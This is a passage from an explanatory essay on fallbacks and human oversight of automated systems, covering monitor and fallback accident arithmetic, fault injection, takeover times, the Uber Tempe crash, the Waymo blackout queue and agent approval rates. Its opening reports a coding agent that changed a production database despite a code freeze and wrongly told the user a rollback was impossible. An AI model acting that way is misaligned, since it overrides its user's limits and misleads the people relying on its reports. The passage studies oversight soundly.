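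The agent's replies to Lemkin wrongly ruled out a rollback. LatestLY quotes his later post that the rollback did work, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. By either account the data was recoverable, and he got it back by ignoring the agent's replies. As in the Cruise collision, the failed component was a poor source of information about the fallback.

Lemkin had no barrier between the agent and the live data. The code freeze was only an instruction, and an agent doing development work could change the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. If the separation works, it protects the live data even when an agent disregards its instructions.

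### Counting accidents along the whole chain

The quality of the monitor and the fallback have to be considered together. Suppose a system processes 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The monitor detects 95 per cent of the hazards, and the fallback succeeds 99 per cent of the time. For simplicity, each missed hazard or failed fallback counts as one accident. The monitor misses 50 hazards, and the fallback fails on 9.5 of the other 950. The table compares this system with improved versions.

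| Detection | Fallback success | Missed hazards | Failed fallbacks | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 50 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 50 | 0.95 | 51 |
| 99% | 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 10 | 0.99 | 11 |

Making the fallback ten times as reliable prevents fewer than 9 accidents, while better detection prevents about 40. Once detection reaches 99 per cent, missed hazards and failed fallbacks cause about the same number of accidents, and the same improvement to the fallback nearly halves the total.

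Needless fallbacks add to the harm. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, as in the earlier monitor example, there are about 50,000 needless fallbacks. If one in 10,000 causes an accident, they add 5 accidents and raise the first system's total to about 65.

The operator could lower the alarm threshold to detect more hazards. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the same monitor would detect 99 per cent of hazards with about 17 per cent false alarms. Needless fallbacks would then cause about 17 accidents, but total accidents would fall to 37. At 99.9 per cent detection, 42 per cent of harmless inputs would trigger an alarm and the total would rise again, to 53. The threshold can be set lower when the fallback is safer. If a needless fallback were ten times as dangerous, even lowering the threshold to reach 99 per cent detection would raise the total, from about 109 to 187.

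The calculation also assumes that the fallback works as well in the hazards that trigger it as it does in tests. If the original fault also disables the fallback in 5 per cent of detected hazards, the number of failed fallbacks rises from 9.5 to about 57. An average from tests in which everything else works would not include these extra failures.

### Fault injection, drills and the safety case

Engineers can measure how often a fallback works by causing faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. They might disconnect a camera, delay a signal or replace the model's output with a wrong one, then count how often the system reaches a safe state. Jäger and colleagues tested their design for mobile robots this way. The design remained safe under the injected faults and contained the errors of a controller that had learned by imitation. These results support claims about those robots and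 faults, but not about other systems or conditions, such as a car on a wet road.

By the 3/n rule given earlier, showing a success rate of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing at least 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000. These figures hold only if the trials differ enough to count as independent.

*Safety* also suggests injecting wrong predictions during normal operation, so that developers have to build a system that can handle them. A hospital could add an old urgent scan to the queue with the label "routine" and see whether anyone notices the wrong label. The scan would need an invented patient name, and someone would have to watch the test so that it doesn't delay a real patient.

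Drills test the people and procedures around the software. A company can restore last night's backup on an empty machine and time the process. The hospital can switch off the X-ray model one morning and check that every scan still reaches a radiologist. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". Regular drills would probably have exposed this problem earlier.

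*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how such results help design the safeguards. Testing provides known failures and alarm thresholds, and verification provides the limits that the monitor enforces. The results also belong in a safety case, a structured argument that divides a claim about safety into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the first system in the calculation, the main claim might be "at most 70 accidents per million inputs".

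| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 1,000 inputs per million are hazardous | Records from the same operating domain |
| The monitor detects at least 95% of hazards | Tests on known hazards of each kind |
| The fallback succeeds at least 99% of the time | At least 300 varied fault-injection trials without a failure |
| At most 5% of harmless inputs trigger an alarm | Alarm records that people have reviewed |
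| At most 1 needless fallback in 10,000 causes an accident | About 30,000 needless fallbacks without an accident |
| No single fault disables both the main model and the fallback | A design review, and injected faults in every shared part |

The claim about needless fallbacks is hard to support before launch, because the system must process about 600,000 inputs to produce 30,000 such fallbacks. A supplier could collect this evidence under close supervision and expand the service in steps.

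A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody has listed. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. After an event like this, engineers should add it to the injected faults and repeat the tests before relying on the old figures again.

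## Handing over to a person who can act

Calling a person is a working fallback only if that person has enough time, understands the situation, has the means to act, and is free when the call comes. If each condition held in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 81 per cent. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop function, but this does not help when everyone who could use it is busy.

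### Enough time

Most of the evidence on how quickly people take over comes from driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself while the participant watches the road, reads or plays a game. The car then issues a takeover request, and researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake or steer. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if the request came as a sound or vibration, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Real drivers may go months without a takeover, so the laboratory figures are probably too low.

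An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest people take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency, and the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A driver can also have their hands on the wheel before they are fully in control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds before their steering was steady again.

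UN Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum time for drivers to take over from cars that keep their own lane on motorways. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over, which it must intensify after at most four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h, the highest speed the original version allowed, and 361 metres at 130 km/h, which a later amendment permits.

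Most drivers can make a first movement within ten seconds, but the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed longer, and Merat and colleagues found that steady steering took longer too. The regulation is still reasonable because it also requires the car to keep driving during the ten seconds, brake by itself if a collision is imminent, and stop if nobody responds. A designer who can't make the car stop by itself would have to allow enough time for the slowest driver.

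### Understanding the situation

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

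| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg. It then classifies her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, but Uber has programmed a one-second delay to prevent needless braking. |
| About 1 | The employee, who has been looking at a television programme on her phone, looks up. |
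| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down. |
| 0.02 | The employee starts to steer. |

The system had detected something for more than five seconds, but it gave the employee only a fifth of a second's warning, too little for any driver in the takeover studies to use. In effect, Uber was relying on her to notice the danger without an alarm. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one.

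The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem 35 years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Her argument goes like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks that they can specify, so the operator is left with those that nobody knew how to automate, which are often the hardest.
2. Skills fade without use. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand is out of practice when the automation fails, which is also when the process is likely to behave unusually.
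3. The operator has to watch for rare failures in the meantime, but even a motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

Better automation therefore makes each remaining intervention harder, and Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Later evidence supports the claim about lost practice, though not for every skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hands-on flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced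 AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

Bainbridge's remedies included regular periods of manual control, simulator practice, and training in general strategies, which is needed because operators can't rehearse unforeseen faults. In the invented hospital, radiologists read a weekly sample of scans to check for drift. Reading these scans would also keep them in practice, as long as they don't see the model's labels first.

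Robotaxi companies already use some of these measures. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff assist driverless vehicles. Waymo replied that its staff train on recordings of real events and must requalify every six months. May Mobility replied that it turns sessions its staff could have handled better into training simulations. The companies also avoid some of the problem of long periods of monitoring by having the vehicle send a request when it needs help. Waymo's remote assistants don't monitor any particular car. They answer a question sent by one car and then wait for the next, which may come from another city.

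A remote assistant who joins only when a question arrives has had no time to lose concentration, but also doesn't know what happened beforehand. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

### Means to act: advice or remote driving

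That car followed wrong advice even though its software is supposed to reject unsafe suggestions. All seven companies gave the senator a similar assurance. The companies differ, Waymo and Tesla most clearly, in how much a remote person can do when advice isn't enough.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | Answers the car's questions and suggests paths around obstacles | Gives advice, changes the route, moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards, restarts its systems |
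| Remote driving | None, apart from a tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) | A last resort. The operator can take control at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Use so far | The tool had never been used outside training by February 2026 | Described as rare, without figures |
| Location of staff | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California |

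Advice is safer than remote driving when the remote operator's view of the road is incomplete or delayed, because the car can check the advice against what its own sensors detect. But advice can't help if the car rejects every suggestion or its planning software has failed. Without remote driving, someone then has to go to the car and move it. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that a badly placed car can be moved without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

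Delay in the connection matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 5.4 metres at 40 mph, which is a good reason for Tesla's speed limit. The office also criticises the delay for Waymo's staff abroad, which is typically 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for those in the United States. This difference hardly matters for advice, because it adds a fifth of a second to an exchange that already takes seconds while a person looks at the pictures and decides. It matters more whether the assistant knows the local rules about school buses. Waymo replies that its staff abroad learn local road rules, but it requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one.

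None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles receive human help. Waymo argues that the number of requests would be misleading, since its cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen, but the change fits Bainbridge's prediction that people are left with whatever the software can't yet do.

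Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, describes a stricter principle under which a lorry should remain safe even if, for whatever reason, no remote assistant responds. It would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Remote assistants are then needed mainly to keep the service running. This works for one lorry with somewhere to pull over, but a blackout in San Francisco showed the problems that can arise when hundreds of vehicles wait for answers at once.

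### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E power substation cut off electricity to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

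The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and at first most had little trouble. As the blackout continued into the evening, requests for confirmation arrived faster than the assistants could answer them. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply, which added to the traffic jams.

The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Waymo told the paper that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stoppages rather than cars.

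People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Mass Transit (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, and that he continued to send locations over the next three hours.

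The mayor had to step in because the telephone line for emergency crews was overloaded too. The city's Department of Emergency Management called it 31 times, and one staff member was on hold for 53 minutes. The firefighters at the scene understood the situation best, but they couldn't tell the cars to move, and the people who could weren't free to answer.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in stages. At the hearing, it said that it hadn't stopped sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

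His distinction is useful, although the software contributed to the problem by requesting confirmations that many cars may not have needed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles every request separately. He also questions whether a car should count as fully able to reach a safe state by itself if it pauses in an active lane until a person answers, in a situation where a human driver would not pause.

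Tesla (2026) told California's utilities commission that its own cars had completed all their rides that day. But Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* makes clear that these were cars with driver assistance and a human driver in each one. The comparison shows that a driver on board can deal with a dark traffic light, but it provides no evidence about Tesla's remote staff.

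Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power outages so they cross dark intersections more decisively. It has also trained the staff on its emergency line and introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing that the company now keeps a line to the city open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars it has per remote assistant, or when it would have more capacity.

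### Why the queue grew

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue can form. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. These worldwide figures are from February 2026, not from the day of the blackout. The request times and rates below are invented.

If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car might ask for help every 30 minutes, which makes 100 requests a minute across the fleet. If something causes each car to ask every 15 minutes, requests rise to 200 a minute and the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

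The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If a car drives for 15 minutes after each answer, the assistants can keep 140 × 15 = 2,100 cars moving. The other 900 are stationary at any moment, either waiting or getting help, and each stop lasts about six and a half minutes. Doubling the rate of requests therefore multiplies the number of stationary cars by 18, from about 50 on the ordinary day to 900.

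Seventy assistants would still seem like plenty to someone planning from ordinary days. If the cars ask for help independently, requests average 100 per minute with a standard deviation of 10, because busy moments for some cars usually coincide with quiet ones for others. More than 140 requests would then arrive in fewer than one minute in 10,000. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time, so their requests no longer average out. Records from ordinary days would not show this risk, even if they covered years.

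Better software can make the shortage worse. Waymo told Markey that improvements had materially reduced its cars' requests per mile, and that its staffing levels would change accordingly. Suppose ordinary requests fall by half, to 50 a minute, and the company reduces the team to 40 assistants, who can handle 80 requests a minute. If an event that the software can't resolve causes 200 requests a minute, the queue grows by 120 a minute instead of 60, and eventually 1,800 cars stand still.

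Hiring enough people for the worst day is expensive. If every car asked once every five minutes, the company would need 300 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo's update instead reduces the number of questions cars ask. This should help in the next power cut, but it removes some of the human checks at dark intersections and may not help in other emergencies, such as an earthquake. One assistant could also confirm an outage for the whole area, but a mistake would then affect every car there.

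The operator can also reduce the number of cars in service. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and withdraws cars if necessary. This is the most general remedy because it works whatever the cause of the requests, as long as the operator acts before the streets are blocked. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want additional permit requirements for companies with large fleets, which would have to show that they can handle large-scale failures.

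The invented hospital has the same weakness. If a faulty update to the scanners makes every image look unfamiliar, the monitor may refer all 110 of the day's scans to radiologists who can take only 20 a day. The hospital should decide in advance which scans the radiologists read first and whom it can call in to help.

### Reviewing a machine's output

A person who is available and has plenty of time may still approve a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

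| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists may behave differently when a real patient depends on them, and the experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make. But rarer errors could make people trust the suggestions even more.

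In the earlier invented example, the X-ray model mislabelled 400 of 10,000 scans. If radiologists read those 400 scans without seeing the model's label and get 80 per cent right, 80 errors remain. If they see the label first and get only 46 per cent right, 216 remain. The hospital could hide the label until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. This takes more time than approving labels, so it makes most sense for the referred cases.

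Frequent false alarms also weaken human checks, and they are very common in intensive care. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients for 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and 89 per cent of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms that the researchers checked were false. Nurses have other patients to look after, so telling them to pay more attention will achieve less than removing the false alarms.

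Software agents raise the same problem when they ask for permission. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user before changing files or running most commands. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests may well be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. To find out, someone would have to insert harmful requests and count how often users approve them, much as the hospital adds a wrongly labelled scan to its queue.

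Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking for approval each time in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

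That is plausible, and it may be a better use of people's attention than clicking through hundreds of approval requests. However, experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, or because an agent that doesn't stop for approval gets further before anyone corrects it. Interrupting also works only while somebody is watching, and Bainbridge thought people could keep that up for about half an hour. If they look away even briefly, an agent can delete a database before they notice.

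An agent can help its user supervise it by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as its users interrupted it. Users know what to think about when the agent asks about an ambiguous instruction, but often don't when it asks them to approve yet another command. The agent asks only about uncertainties it detects, though, so questions can't replace approval for irreversible actions. If the agent asks for approval only before irreversible actions, the user gets fewer requests and has more reason to read each one.

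### Safety or someone to blame

People make a valuable fallback because they are the only component of these systems that can respond sensibly to situations no designer foresaw. In San Francisco, people moved cars by hand, relayed the locations of blocked fire engines and decided to take the fleet off the streets. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, still meet situations they have no script for. The Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier shows that a well-organised combination of radiologists and software can work at scale.

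Critics reply that a person is often there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, an operator with little real control can protect a company and its technology by absorbing the responsibility for an accident. The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the employee behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame because she had been watching a television programme at work, but Uber had designed the delay before the alarm, reduced the crew and failed to supervise her properly.

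In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to supervise algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposes requiring agencies to show that the supervision works before they use an algorithm. This is practical for decisions made in an office, because researchers can test people on cases where the algorithm's error is known, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

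His proposal also suggests that an operator should answer for a mistake only if the company gave her a manageable workload and the time, information and means to do the job. A company that wants to rely on people should therefore publish how often its system calls them, how long they take to answer the slowest calls, and how often they correct a wrong output. The robotaxi companies refuse to disclose how often people help their vehicles, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would be fair to hold their operators responsible.
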